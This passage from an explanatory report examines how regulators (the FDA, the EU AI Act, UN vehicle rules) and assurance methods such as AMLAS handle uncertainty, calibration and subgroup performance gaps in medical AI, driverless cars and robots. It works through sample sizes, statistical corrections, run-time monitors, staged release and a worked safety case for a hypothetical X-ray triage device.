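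Asking too often is also a problem, because a person who answers 50 pointless questions a day may start to answer without looking. *Introspective Planning* (Liang, Zhang and Fisac, 2024) tries to reduce needless questions by giving the language model worked examples of clear, ambiguous and unsafe instructions before it scores the actions. Both methods decide before the robot moves, so they can't detect a slipping grasp, as failure detectors such as *SAFE* are meant to do.

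### When the person at risk receives no report

A driverless car has to act on its own uncertainty, because it can't rely on a person to choose from a set of possible labels. The right action depends on the possible harm as well as on the most probable label. Suppose that hitting a person is 1,000 times as bad as slowing down unnecessarily, and 50 times as bad as an unnecessary emergency stop. The car should then slow down when the chance of a person ahead exceeds 0.1%, and brake hard when it exceeds 2%, even though "shadow" could still be by far the most probable label at both points.

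Slowing early makes a large difference. A car that takes half a second to react and then brakes at 7 metres per second squared needs about 21 metres to stop from 50 km/h but only 9 metres from 30 km/h. If a child runs out 12 metres ahead, the slower car stops in time, while the faster one hits the child at about 40 km/h.

The benefit of a car slowing down when it is uncertain depends on whether its uncertainty estimate is reliable for the person in front of it. If a detector estimates a 0.05% probability that a half-hidden child is present when the true figure is 5%, the car will not slow down. Limits that do not depend on the detector, such as a low maximum speed near schools, can partly make up for such errors.

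## What do laws, regulators and standards now demand?

Medical regulators have started to ask developers for results by subgroup, but few binding rules cover how reliably a system reports its own uncertainty. Much of the detail is in guidance, which describes how a regulator thinks companies can comply with the law but lets them comply in other ways. Technical standards, which engineering bodies write, are also voluntary unless a law, a regulator or a customer requires them.

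### Medical devices in the United States

To sell a new medical device in the US, a company usually has to show the FDA either that there is reasonable assurance the device is safe and effective, or that it is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. An AI device can qualify by being substantially equivalent to a device without AI. Companies must also validate their designs and report deaths, serious injuries and malfunctions. These duties are binding but general. A 2022 law addresses bias more specifically by requiring companies to submit diversity action plans for studies of certain devices.

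The FDA gives more detailed advice in *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025), which it issued as draft guidance that January. Taylor (2026) reports in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* that the guidance was still a draft in October 2026, and that finalising it is one of the agency's top priorities for the 2027 fiscal year. Final guidance on pulse oximeters, which overestimate oxygen levels more in patients with darker skin, is a second-tier priority.

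Even the final version will not be binding, because "should" in FDA guidance means "recommended". Companies still have a strong reason to follow it, since the FDA also decides on their applications.

In draft guidance, the FDA recommends that developers report performance by sex, age, race, ethnicity, disease severity, clinical site and equipment. The test data should generally come from different sites than the training data, and the agency suggests at least three geographically diverse US sites. The FDA warns that a device that works badly for a group could be unsafe for that group, which may limit the patients for whom the company can market it. A warning on the label may not be enough to control this risk. The draft does not set a maximum performance gap between groups.

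It also requires little evidence about small groups. Unless a company makes a specific claim about a group, its study needs only "reasonable numbers" of patients from that group, not enough to prove that the device works for them. In an example from the FDA, fictional software that screens heart recordings for "Disease X" is tested on 25,000 patients. The software passes if the lower end of the 95% confidence interval for its sensitivity is at least 75% and it meets a similar test for the share of flagged patients who are ill. The FDA gives a sensitivity for each racial group but leaves the intervals blank. The table fills them in for some groups, assuming that 20% of each group has the disease, as in the whole study.

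| | Patients | Patients with the disease | Sensitivity | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 25,000 | 5,000 | 84.0% | 83% to 85% |
| White | 18,875 | 3,775 | 85.3% | 84% to 86% |
| Black or African American | 3,400 | 680 | 82.9% | 80% to 86% |
| American Indian or Alaska Native | 325 | 65 | 81.6% | 71% to 89% |
| Native Hawaiian or Pacific Islander | 75 | 15 | 83.6% | 59% to 95% |

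The software passes easily, although its true sensitivity in the two smallest groups could be well below 75%. In the example's summary for users, the FDA cautions that performance may be uncertain in people under 40 because they made up only 10% of participants. It gives no such caution about the racial groups that made up 1.3% and 0.3%.

Hospitals have a separate duty under a 2024 Affordable Care Act rule. Those that receive federal money had until May 2025 to make reasonable efforts to identify decision tools that use traits such as race, sex or age, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from them.

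### What the FDA means by uncertainty

The FDA uses "uncertainty" in several senses, most of which describe the study rather than an individual patient. For example, the interval of 83% to 85% around the software's sensitivity shows how precisely the study measured an average. With ten times as many patients, the interval would be about a third as wide, but a doctor would know no more about whether a particular patient's result is right.

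Developers should also describe the uncertainty in the reference standard, which is the best available evidence of who is ill. If clinicians supplied that evidence, the description should include how much they disagreed. For some devices, the FDA suggests measuring the same patient repeatedly to see how much the output varies. But an output can be repeatable and still wrong, as when ten recordings of the same healthy heart all get a score of 0.9.

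The FDA's draft guidance also recommends that developers explain any calibration of the model's output, and it lists calibration plots among the ways to evaluate a risk score. The public summary of a device should describe the "statistical confidence level of predictions" where this applies. But the draft sets no limit on calibration error, and it does not recommend that every device report its uncertainty or withhold a prediction when uncertainty is high.

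The Disease X software does neither of these things. It shows one of three messages: the disease is present, the disease is unlikely, or the recording failed a quality check. Only 55% of flagged patients have the disease, and because they all get the same message, a doctor can't tell which results are the most doubtful.

The quality check is a form of abstention, and the FDA warns that it can make a device look better than it is. Suppose two phone apps use the same network to find skin cancer, and 100 of the test photographs show a cancer. The network finds 76 of the 80 clear cases and 8 of the 20 difficult ones. An app that accepts every photograph has a sensitivity of 84%. If the other app rejects the 20 difficult photographs as too poor to read, its sensitivity rises to 95%, although it finds 76 cancers instead of 84. The FDA recommends that developers report how many cases a quality check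 rejects and recalculate the results as if the network had got all of them wrong, which here gives 76%. Developers who also counted rejections by skin tone would learn whether the app rejects photographs of some skin tones more often.

### Changes after a device is on sale

Hospitals' patients and equipment change, and companies update their models. The FDA recommends that companies monitor their devices' inputs and performance. It does not generally require a monitoring plan for devices cleared as equivalent to one already on the market, but it can make such a plan a condition of sale for riskier or new types of device.

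The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), which is final but non-binding guidance, covers device updates. In such a plan, a company describes the changes it intends to make, how it will develop and test them, and their benefits and risks. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the company can make those changes without a new application for each one. The testing should ensure that the device stays safe and effective across the populations it is meant for. Testing matters for thresholds as well as accuracy, because an update to the breast screening software from the MASAI trial, for example, could change which women get a second reader.

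### The consultation on generative AI

The FDA is considering more explicit tests of uncertainty for devices that use generative AI, such as chatbots that give medical advice. It published a discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, in August 2026 and took comments until 19 October. The paper is neither draft nor final guidance and changes no policy.

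The FDA's discussion paper rates a device's risk by how independently it acts and how much harm a wrong output could do. Developers would then test its competence in a way "inspired, at a high level, by how human clinicians are evaluated", according to Axios' *FDA considers assessing AI devices like doctors* (2026). Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), an analysis by a regulatory consultancy, lists ten areas for testing. One covers calibration, uncertainty and deferral to clinicians, and treats false confidence about disputed or outdated information as a safety failure. Another compares performance across demographic groups, dialects, accents and literacy levels. The tests would apply to the finished device, not only to its language model. If the FDA adopted them, a chatbot that guessed drug doses could fail even if its guesses were usually right.

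The most disputed idea is that the FDA might accept more uncertainty about a device's benefits and risks before sale if the company monitors it closely afterwards. Innolitics, which sells services to device companies, strongly supports this, arguing that a study before sale covers one version of a model in one population, whereas monitoring can reveal failures that nobody predicted. Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, notes that the FDA offered a similar trade in earlier guidance but has been reluctant to make it in practice. She also objects that the paper does not explain how developers should derive the criteria a device must meet.

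In *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce supports the risk framework but wants the FDA to refine it, and warns that a badly designed one could delay patients' access to useful tools. The law firm Covington notes in *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) that the FDA's paper does not link levels of risk to specific amounts of evidence. The agency received more than 500 comments, with conflicting advice, according to RAPS's *GenAI*.

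Monitoring is a weak substitute for earlier testing when a group is small. If clinicians review 1,000 of a device's answers and 1% concern a particular group, they see only ten answers about that group. Even if all ten are correct, the true error rate for the group could be as high as 26%. By the time reviewers have seen enough answers to find a serious problem, the device may have given bad advice to many more patients in the group. Monitoring is much better at detecting changes that affect everyone, such as an update to the underlying language model.

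### The European Union's AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, makes some of these recommendations legal duties for "high-risk" systems. Medical AI counts as high-risk if an outside body must assess the device before sale, which is the case for most diagnostic software.

Article 10 requires developers to examine their data for biases that could affect health and safety or lead to unlawful discrimination, and to take measures to detect, prevent and reduce them. The data must be sufficiently representative of the people on whom the system will be used. Under Article 13, the instructions must also give the system's performance for specific groups where appropriate. Like the FDA's draft, the Act sets no maximum gap in performance between groups, so two developers who both examine their data properly could find the same gap in sensitivity and disagree about whether it is acceptable.

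Developers can't measure a racial gap without knowing patients' race, but European data protection law restricts the use of data on ethnicity and health. Article 10 of the EU AI Act originally allowed developers of high-risk systems to use such data when this was strictly necessary to detect and correct bias, with safeguards such as deleting the data afterwards. Amendments in 2026 extended this permission to other AI systems. The provision doesn't require anyone to collect the data, so it doesn't help a developer whose hospitals never recorded skin tone or disability.

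The EU AI Act addresses uncertainty less directly than bias. Article 15 requires appropriate accuracy and robustness throughout a system's life, and requires developers to state its accuracy in the instructions, but does not mention calibration. Article 14 requires developers to design systems so that people can oversee them, which includes interpreting the output correctly and overriding it. A regulator could reasonably conclude that a doctor can't interpret a score of 90% correctly if the prediction is right in only 70% of such cases, but the Act does not state this explicitly.

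Article 14 also requires overseers to be able to remain aware of automation bias. But awareness may not protect patients, since radiology residents made worse decisions when given misleading risk estimates, even though they trusted those estimates less.

These duties do not apply yet. The 2026 amendments postponed them from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as software that triages emergency patients, and from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, including medical devices. Articles 10, 14 and 15 do not apply directly to cars, but the EU must take their requirements into account when it writes new rules for approving vehicles.

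### Driverless vehicles

In June 2026, the United Nations forum that harmonises vehicle rules adopted two regulations on automated driving. UN Regulation No. 185 is for countries where an authority approves each type of vehicle before sale. Global Technical Regulation No. 26 also covers countries such as the United States, where manufacturers certify their own vehicles. No. 185 should take effect around the beginning of 2027, because UN Regulations usually do so at least six months after the UN notifies countries of them. It binds only the countries that apply it. Countries that voted for No. 26 must consider adopting it into their own law but don't have to adopt it.

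Both texts require a safety case (a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is acceptably safe) and monitoring once vehicles are on the road. Neither sets numerical performance targets, so a vehicle doesn't have to detect a set percentage of children, detect them at nearly the same distance as adults, or keep its calibration error below a set figure.

Regulators have good reasons not to set a fixed minimum detection rate. A rate that is safe at 20 km/h may be dangerous at 100 km/h, and manufacturers could tune their systems to pass a test without making them safer in traffic. But without a fixed minimum, the quality of the assessment depends largely on whether the authority asks about children or wheelchair users and has the expertise to judge the answer.

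Germany's 2021 law on autonomous driving forbids a system from weighing people's lives by their personal characteristics when it can't avoid endangering someone. The rule concerns deliberate choices between people, so it would not obviously cover a car that detects children later than adults if nobody programmed it to prefer adults.

Voluntary standards describe how engineers should look for weaknesses in vehicle systems. ISO 21448 (2022) covers harm from systems that have no broken parts but are not good enough for the situation, such as a detector that misses a half-hidden child. Engineers who follow it identify conditions that could trigger such failures and search for ones they have not yet thought of. ISO/PAS 8800 (2024) adds advice on AI components in vehicles and on the data used to train and test them. UL 4600, first published in 2020, lists what the safety case for an autonomous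 vehicle should cover but lets developers decide what performance is good enough.

### Robots and other machines

The EU's Machinery Regulation is binding and applies from 20 January 2027. If a safety function relies on machine learning and can change its own behaviour, an outside body has to assess it before sale. Such a machine must not act beyond its defined task and space, and people must be able to correct it at any time. Designers also have to allow for differences in operators' size, strength and stamina, but this requirement covers the machine's design, not a network's error rates. The 2026 amendments to the AI Act leave AI in machinery mainly to this regulation so that manufacturers avoid overlapping rules.

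The 2025 edition of ISO 10218, the main standard for industrial robots, limits how hard a robot may press or strike each part of the body when it shares a space with people. These limits protect workers even if the robot's network is overconfident. But they come from an earlier specification whose pressure limits are based on pain tests with 100 healthy adults, so they are a poor guide for robots in care homes, which the standard was not written for.

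For surgical robots, the FDA published draft guidance in September 2026, and Taylor reports that the agency also wants to finalise it quickly.

### Required, recommended and absent

| | Required | Recommended or voluntary | Absent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical devices, US | Evidence of safety and effectiveness, or of equivalence; diversity plans for certain studies | Results by subgroup; confidence intervals; an explanation of any calibration (draft of January 2025) | A maximum gap between groups; a maximum calibration error; a confidence figure for each patient |
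| Generative AI devices, US | The same as for other devices | No specific guidance yet; the FDA has consulted on testing subgroups, calibration and deferral | Agreed criteria for passing the tests |
| High-risk AI, EU | Checks for bias, representative data, human oversight and stated accuracy, from December 2027 or August 2028 | Use of sensitive data to detect bias, which is permitted under conditions | A maximum gap between groups; a calibration requirement |
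| Driverless vehicles, UN | A safety case and monitoring, in countries that apply the rules | ISO 21448, ISO/PAS 8800 and UL 4600 | Numerical targets for performance, whether overall, by group or for calibration |
| Robots and machinery, EU | Outside assessment of self-changing safety functions; design for different operators, from January 2027 | Force and pressure limits in ISO 10218 | A maximum gap in detection between groups; a calibration requirement |

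## How can a developer show before deployment that the requirements are met?

The UN rules for driverless vehicles require a safety case but no particular detection rate, and neither the FDA's draft guidance nor the EU's AI Act sets a maximum gap between groups. Developers therefore have to choose their own limits and justify confidence that a system stays within them, which engineers call assurance.

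In *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021) set out a six-stage method they developed at the University of York. Developers work out what the network must do for the whole system to be safe, turn that into measurable requirements, collect data, train the network, verify it independently, and install it. Each stage adds evidence and part of the argument to the safety case, and a failure can send developers back to an earlier stage. In *Safety assurance of Machine Learning for autonomous systems*, Paterson, Hawkins and Picardi (2025) report that AMLAS is used in healthcare, cars and aerospace.

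A hypothetical device illustrates how the stages work. It checks chest X-rays in emergency departments for a collapsed lung, which can kill a patient who waits too long for treatment. If it finds one, it moves the X-ray to the front of the radiologist's queue. A radiologist still reads every X-ray.

### From hazards to measurable requirements

The developer starts by identifying the harm a wrong output could do. If the device misses a collapsed lung, the patient may wait for hours. If it raises too many false alarms, other urgent patients wait longer. Radiologists may also read unflagged X-rays less carefully, as British screening readers seem to have done when a mammogram had no AI marks. Patients bear all of these risks, although only the radiologist sees the output.

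Next, the developer defines the operational design domain. The device is for frontal X-rays, taken on three models of machine, of adults who have not yet been treated. Treated patients are excluded because doctors can treat a collapsed lung with a chest tube, and a network can use the tube as a shortcut to the diagnosis.

The developer then has to define "safe" in terms that a test can measure. Hawkins and colleagues give the example of a car that must locate pedestrians correctly when it is 50 metres from a crossing. They translate this into a rule that each box the network draws may be at most 10% larger than the smallest box that would contain the whole pedestrian. Experts or simulations have to confirm that the car would be safe if the network obeyed this rule. The limits should also reflect how much harm each error does, since reading a 40 mph sign as 70 is worse than reading it as 30.

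AMLAS always requires limits on performance and on robustness, which is the network's ability to cope with variation, including differences between patients of different ethnicities. It does not prescribe a limit for each subgroup or for uncertainty, so the developer has to add these. For the X-ray device, these added limits might be as follows, with ten subgroups defined by age, sex, race and whether the patient was standing or lying down.

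| | Limit |
|---|---|
| Sensitivity | At least 90% in every subgroup |
| False positive rate | At most 5% in every subgroup |
| Calibration | In every subgroup, the stated probabilities add up to within 20% of the true number of cases |
| Unsuitable images, such as X-rays of children | "Not assessed" for at least 95% |
| Suitable images | "Not assessed" for at most 5% in every subgroup |

Hawkins and colleagues suggest basing such limits on the existing system's performance, published standards, or the views of experts and users. Without the last limit in the table, the device could meet the others by withholding an answer for most of the difficult patients in one subgroup.

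### Data that the developers never see

AMLAS requires data that are relevant, complete, accurate and balanced. Relevant X-rays come from the machines that the hospitals use. Completeness is harder to achieve because conditions can combine in so many ways. Hawkins and colleagues count 16,856 combinations for a network that reads 43 kinds of road sign at seven times of day, in seven kinds of weather and with eight degrees of obstruction. Developers can rarely get data for every combination, so they have to find the missing ones and explain why each gap is acceptable.

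Accuracy depends largely on the labels. In one study of retinal photographs, the same model made 30% fewer errors when three specialists settled their disagreements by discussion instead of by majority vote. Hawkins and colleagues cite a DeepMind model for acute kidney injury as an example of poor balance, because 93.6% of the patients in its training data were male.

Developers divide the data into three sets. They train the network on one and check their progress on another. A separate team keeps the third, the verification data, hidden from them, because developers can always adjust a network to get a particular image right without fixing the general weakness that the image revealed. Unlike the developers, the verification team tries to find realistic ways to make the network fail, looking for difficult combinations that ordinary data rarely contain, such as fog, ice and an oncoming car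 on the wrong side of the road.

### How many cases a test needs

To measure a sensitivity s to within d on either side, with 95% confidence, a test needs about

n = 1.96² × s(1 − s) / d²

true cases. For a sensitivity of 95% and a margin of 5 percentage points, n is 73. As *Bayesian Sample Size Calculations for External Validation Studies of Risk Prediction Models* explains, the complexity of the model makes no difference, because the test only measures the model and does not train it.

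This formula is too optimistic for rates near 100%. If the device misses four of 73 cases, the exact 95% interval runs from 87% to 98.5%, so the developer still can't claim a sensitivity of 90%. The table shows how many cases the developer needs for stronger claims about patients aged 85 or over, assuming that this group accounts for 5% of X-rays and that 1% of all patients have a collapsed lung.

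| Aim, if the true sensitivity is 95% | Cases in the subgroup | X-rays to collect |
|---|---|---|
| Interval of about 5 points either side, by the formula | 73 | 146,000 |
| Exact interval that reaches down only to 90% | 140 | 280,000 |
| 80% chance of showing that sensitivity exceeds 90% | 240 | 480,000 |
| 98% chance of showing that sensitivity exceeds 90% | 430 | 860,000 |

The last row matters because the device has to pass in all ten subgroups. If the results are independent, an 80% chance of passing in each subgroup gives an 11% chance of passing in all ten, while a 98% chance in each gives an 82% chance.

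Sensitivity depends only on patients who have the disease, so developers can search hospital archives for old cases instead of waiting for 860,000 new X-rays. Tests of false positive rates and calibration need the natural mix of patients, but they can also use the many healthy people. To measure an abstention rate of 5% to within one percentage point, a developer needs about 1,825 X-rays from the subgroup, or about 36,500 in total.

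The calculations assume that cases are independent, but two X-rays of the same patient are not. *Reliability-Centered Evaluation of Sparse Longitudinal CT Lesion-Size Forecasting with Conformal Interval Calibration* (2026) checks the coverage of prediction intervals separately for lung, liver and other lesions. Because some patients had several lesions, the researchers treat the exact confidence limits for each type as descriptive rather than as proof.

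A test without failures also puts an upper limit on the likely failure rate. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of n successes in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ, which drops below 5% once p exceeds about 3/n. After n trials without a failure, a developer can therefore be 95% confident that the rate is below about 3/n. In 2016 Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of RAND applied this to deaths on US roads, of which there were about 1.09 per 100 million miles. A driverless fleet would have to cover 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that its death rate was no higher than that of human drivers. Waymo's fleet had driven 271 million miles by June 2026, after years of commercial service, so no developer can collect that much evidence before release.

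### Why a measured gap is never zero

Suppose the device has a true sensitivity of exactly 95% in every subgroup, and the developer tests 73 cases in each. Each measured sensitivity has a standard error of about 2.6 points. Chance alone will then produce an average measured gap of about 3 points between two subgroups, and about 8 points between the best and worst of ten. The second gap is larger because it always compares the highest and lowest results.

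Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, found this problem in all six of the summary measures they examined. They propose a correction:

variance between groups = variance of the measured results − average squared standard error.

If the ten measured sensitivities have a variance of 9 (a standard deviation of 3 points), chance accounts for about 6.5 of it, leaving 2.5 (a standard deviation of 1.6 points). Confidence intervals need a further correction because resampling the data, the usual way to calculate them, adds chance variation a second time. In simulations with 100 equally good groups, uncorrected 95% intervals never contained the true value of zero, while intervals with both corrections contained it more than 99% of the time.

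*Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI* (2026) compares each subgroup with all other patients to find out which are worse off. It applies a Bonferroni correction, which divides the usual 5% limit by the number of comparisons. With ten subgroups, a difference counts only if chance would produce one that large less than 0.5% of the time. This reduces false alarms but makes real gaps harder to confirm. The requirement of 90% sensitivity in every subgroup needs no such correction, because the device must pass all ten tests and adding subgroups gives a bad device no extra chances to pass.

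Some groups are too small for any test. *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (2025) calculates the limit. For example, if a model wrongly flags 30% of healthy people and a group has two healthy members, it will flag both 9% of the time by chance, so even the worst possible result would not prove bias. In *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026), researchers introduced a 15-point gap, and their test confirmed it in 9% of runs with five group members and 95% of runs with 120.

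Defining groups by more traits leaves less data for each group. *A statistical framework for identifying subgroup vulnerability to predictive multiplicity* (2026) tested whether similar models disagree more about some patients than others. There were enough data to test 75% of the groups defined by one trait, 31% of those defined by two, and none of those defined by three.

A clean audit can therefore mean that there is no gap, that the audit examined the wrong features, or that the group was too small (Roy, Girmachew and Chavan, 2026, *KAISEN*). *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* recommends recording such a group as unresolved and turning to other evidence, such as which inputs the model uses and how a person's group could affect those inputs.

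Even with enough data, a developer needs a safety margin. In *The Role of Uncertainty in Assessing the Fairness of Machine Learning Models*, Panero, Wit and Scutari (2026) trained models with a set limit on unfairness and repeated the training on resampled data. The measured unfairness varied around the limit and sometimes exceeded it. Compliance is therefore a matter of probability, and developers who must stay within a limit have to aim below it. How far below depends on the data, as unfairness varied more for records of 5,855 criminal defendants than for those of 20,800 law students.

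Panero and colleagues used regression models, but the same reasoning applies to a gap measured in any network. Suppose a hospital will accept a gap in sensitivity of at most 5 points between two subgroups, and the developer has 240 cases from each. The standard error of the measured gap is about 2 points. For the developer to be 95% confident that the true gap is below 5 points, the measured gap must be no more than about 1.7 points (5 − 1.645 × 2).

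When a result is close to the limit, whether a model passes can depend on the computer that runs it. *Same Model, Different People* (2026) tested identical models with changes in the numerical arithmetic, such as less precise numbers. Six of the 17 pass-or-fail verdicts whose confidence interval included the limit changed, and none of the other 43 did. A developer should therefore run the final tests on the same hardware and software that hospitals will use.

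### What a mathematical proof can add

Formal verification can prove how a network behaves for every input within a stated range, whereas testing checks only a sample. Engineers treat the network as a mathematical function. They might let every pixel of an X-ray vary by a small amount and calculate the lowest and highest values that each internal unit can take. If a unit computes max(0, 2a − b), where a lies between 0.4 and 0.6 and b between 0.1 and 0.3, its output must lie between 0.5 and 1.1. The calculation continues layer by layer to the final scores. If the lowest possible score for "collapsed lung" is still above the highest possible score for "healthy", no change within the range can alter the answer.

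In large networks these ranges usually become too wide to settle the question. The verification software then has to check the on and off cases of each undecided unit separately, and 30 such units can produce a billion combinations. Engineers have verified small networks with few inputs, including one that gives drones steering advice to prevent collisions. But the National Academies judged in 2025 that verification was orders of magnitude short of handling the networks used for perception. The evidence came from a 2023 competition in which the best methods were tested on data sets of tiny images and even medium-sized networks were difficult, so the methods may handle larger networks by now.

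The other obstacle is stating what to prove, and more computing power would not remove it. Hawkins and colleagues note that a proof that an answer stays the same when no pixel changes by more than 0.06 reveals little about the effect of rain. Nobody can write "the car detects every child" as a formula about pixels. Proofs are more practical for the simple software around a network, such as a rule that limits a robot's speed whenever someone is near.

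### Performance in each situation

An average over all conditions can hide a dangerous situation, just as it can hide a subgroup. Herd, Kelly and Trapp (*CUBICS*, 2026) divide the operational design domain into situations and estimate a network's performance in each. They tested a detector on street images from a large US driving data set.

| Situation | People detected | Share |
|---|---|---|
| All images | 16,101 of 24,650 | 65% |
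| Clear weather, daytime | 2,758 of 4,242 | 65% |
| Rain, night | 218 of 375 | 58% |
| Fog, dawn or dusk | 5 of 22 | 23% |

The exact 95% interval for fog runs from 8% to 45%. The estimate is rough but clearly below the average, unless most of the 22 people were in a few similar images.

CUBICS also updates the estimates with data from the road. If the software estimates an 80% chance of fog, a missed person counts as 0.8 of a miss in fog and 0.2 of a miss in clear weather. When there is little data, the estimate stays close to a starting assumption, here 50%. The test images contained only one truck on a foggy night. The detector missed it, and CUBICS estimated the detection rate at 33%, with very high uncertainty. A developer could keep the car off the road in fog or collect more foggy images before release.

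The method overestimates performance in fog if the software mistakes clear weather for fog, because good results from clear days are then counted as fog results. This error is largest where data are scarce. Someone also has to establish whether the detector missed a person, because the detector's own output doesn't show this. Developers could divide each situation by subgroup, such as children, but most data sets would contain very few children in fog.

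### Monitors and a safe fallback

Hawkins and colleagues require developers to predict the errors a network will make and design the rest of the system to stay safe when they happen. In one of their examples, a car uses the majority result from several camera images to decide whether a pedestrian is present. If the result from each image were independently right 80% of the time, the majority of five would be right 94% of the time. The gain is much smaller for a child behind a parked van, because the van may half hide the child in all five images.

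A run-time monitor checks during use that the assumptions behind the safety case still hold. A car whose detector has been tested only in daylight can measure the light and hand control to the driver when it gets too dark, as long as the driver has enough time to respond. The X-ray device can check the patient's age, the machine and the angle of the image, and compare the network's internal signals with those from the training images. If a check fails, the device shows "not assessed".

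The fallback also has to be safe for the patients it applies to most often. The device places "not assessed" X-rays ahead of unflagged ones, because sending them to the back of the queue would make a subgroup with many unclear images wait longer than before. If the software stops working altogether, the hospital goes back to ordering the queue as it did before.

### From a silent trial to full release

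In a silent trial, which Hawkins and colleagues call a shadow deployment, the device processes live X-rays but staff don't see its output. The developer later compares the output with the radiologists' findings. In a trial of 40,000 X-rays, about 400 patients would have a collapsed lung, but only about 20 of them would be 85 or over, too few to confirm the device's sensitivity in that subgroup. The trial can still show whether the images arrive correctly and how often the device returns "not assessed" for each subgroup.

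The developer needs a supervised trial to find out how radiologists react to the device, because a silent trial can't show this. Hawkins and colleagues describe a supervised trial in which a hospital uses retinal software for six months while clinicians make every decision and can override the software. In the X-ray trial, a second radiologist could reread a sample of unflagged images to check whether the first had become less careful.

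The developer can then release the device in stages, for example to one hospital, then five, then fifty, with stopping rules written in advance. One rule might halt the release if the device misses three or more of the first ten cases in any subgroup. A device with a sensitivity of 95% would trigger this rule only about 1% of the time in a given subgroup. A rule based on ten cases can detect a severe weakness but will often miss a moderate one. It would stop the release 83% of the time if the true sensitivity were 60%, but only 32% of the time if it were 80%.

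After release, monitoring has to separate lasting changes from chance. Roy and colleagues tested a standard method, the cumulative sum, on the gap in error rates between insurance groups. After each period, the monitor calculates

new sum = max(0, old sum + gap − usual gap − allowance)

and raises an alarm when the sum reaches a threshold. Suppose the usual gap is 3 points, the allowance is 1 and the threshold is 10. If the gap rises to 8 points and stays there, the sum goes from 4 to 8 to 12 and sets off the alarm in the third period. If the gap returns to 3 after one bad period, the sum shrinks back to zero.

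In the simulations, false alarms and missed changes depended more on the set of simulated patients than on the disease, so a threshold that works in one hospital may fail in another. Small subgroups are also a problem because they contain few cases. Among 1,200 X-rays, about 12 would show a collapsed lung, and usually at most one of those would be from a patient aged 85 or over. For such a subgroup, the hospital can more usefully track how often the device flags a patient or shows "not assessed", because this doesn't require a diagnosis.

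### A short safety case

AMLAS supplies patterns for the argument. Each has a main claim at the top, narrower claims beneath it and evidence at the bottom, with places for assumptions and justifications. The main claim here is that the device is acceptably safe for ordering the X-ray queue in the stated conditions. The table gives four of the narrower claims with invented results.

| Claim | Evidence | Rebuttal | Answer |
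|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity is at least 90% in patients aged 85 or over | Independent test: 409 of 430 cases found (95%; interval 93% to 97%) | The archive may contain only the cases that doctors noticed | The team chose patients who also had a CT scan that day and took the diagnosis from the scan |
| The network detects the disease, not signs of treatment | Every test X-ray dates from before treatment | Oxygen masks could be another shortcut | Too few test images show a mask, so the device gives "not assessed" for them |
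| The device recognises unsuitable images | "Not assessed" for 970 of 1,000 | New kinds of unsuitable image may look different | Separate software checks age, machine and angle |
| Patients whom the device misses still get help in time | In the supervised trial, radiologists read every unflagged X-ray within two hours | Waits may be longer on busy nights | If the wait exceeds two hours, the hospital switches the device off and calls in another radiologist |

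The rebuttals strengthen the argument when they lead to changes. The developer could not show that masks were harmless, so the safety case excludes them from the operational design domain. If masks were common among the sickest patients, that exclusion would need its own justification.

### Objections to this kind of evidence

Critics argue that safety cases invite confirmation bias, because the people who write them set out to show that a system is safe. In 2006 a British Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review (2009) found that the aircraft's safety case had missed the danger, partly because those responsible assumed from the start that the aircraft was safe. Hidden verification data and written rebuttals make such an assumption harder to maintain, especially if the verification team works for another organisation.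 These measures can't remove the problem entirely, because outside reviewers still depend on the developer for much of their information.

Critics also object that tests miss rare events. They are right about failures that occur once in millions of miles or patients, and more testing before release will not change that. A developer can still reduce the harm from these failures by setting independent limits on speed or force, providing a fallback, and releasing the system slowly enough to reveal problems while few people are exposed. The National Academies add that engineers have concentrated on how networks perform in expected conditions and largely neglected resilience, a system's ability to recover from conditions that nobody predicted.

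Evidence about one set of weights may not apply after retraining. AMLAS requires developers to repeat the deployment stage for every update, and they will usually need to repeat the verification too. They can save effort by running both versions on the same cases and counting only the disagreements. Suppose the new version of the X-ray device misses 18 cases that the old one found and finds four that the old one missed, so that sensitivity on the 430 cases falls from 95% to 92%. If each version had been tested on different patients, a fall that large could be chance (p = 0.05). On the same patients, an 18-to-4 split is very unlikely to be chance (p = 0.004), and the developer should hold back the update.

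Developers also learn something about the hidden cases each time a version is tested on them. If they submit 20 versions and release the one that scores best, they have partly fitted the device to the verification data, even though they have never seen the images. The verification team can limit this by reporting only whether a version passed, restricting the number of attempts, and regularly replacing old cases.
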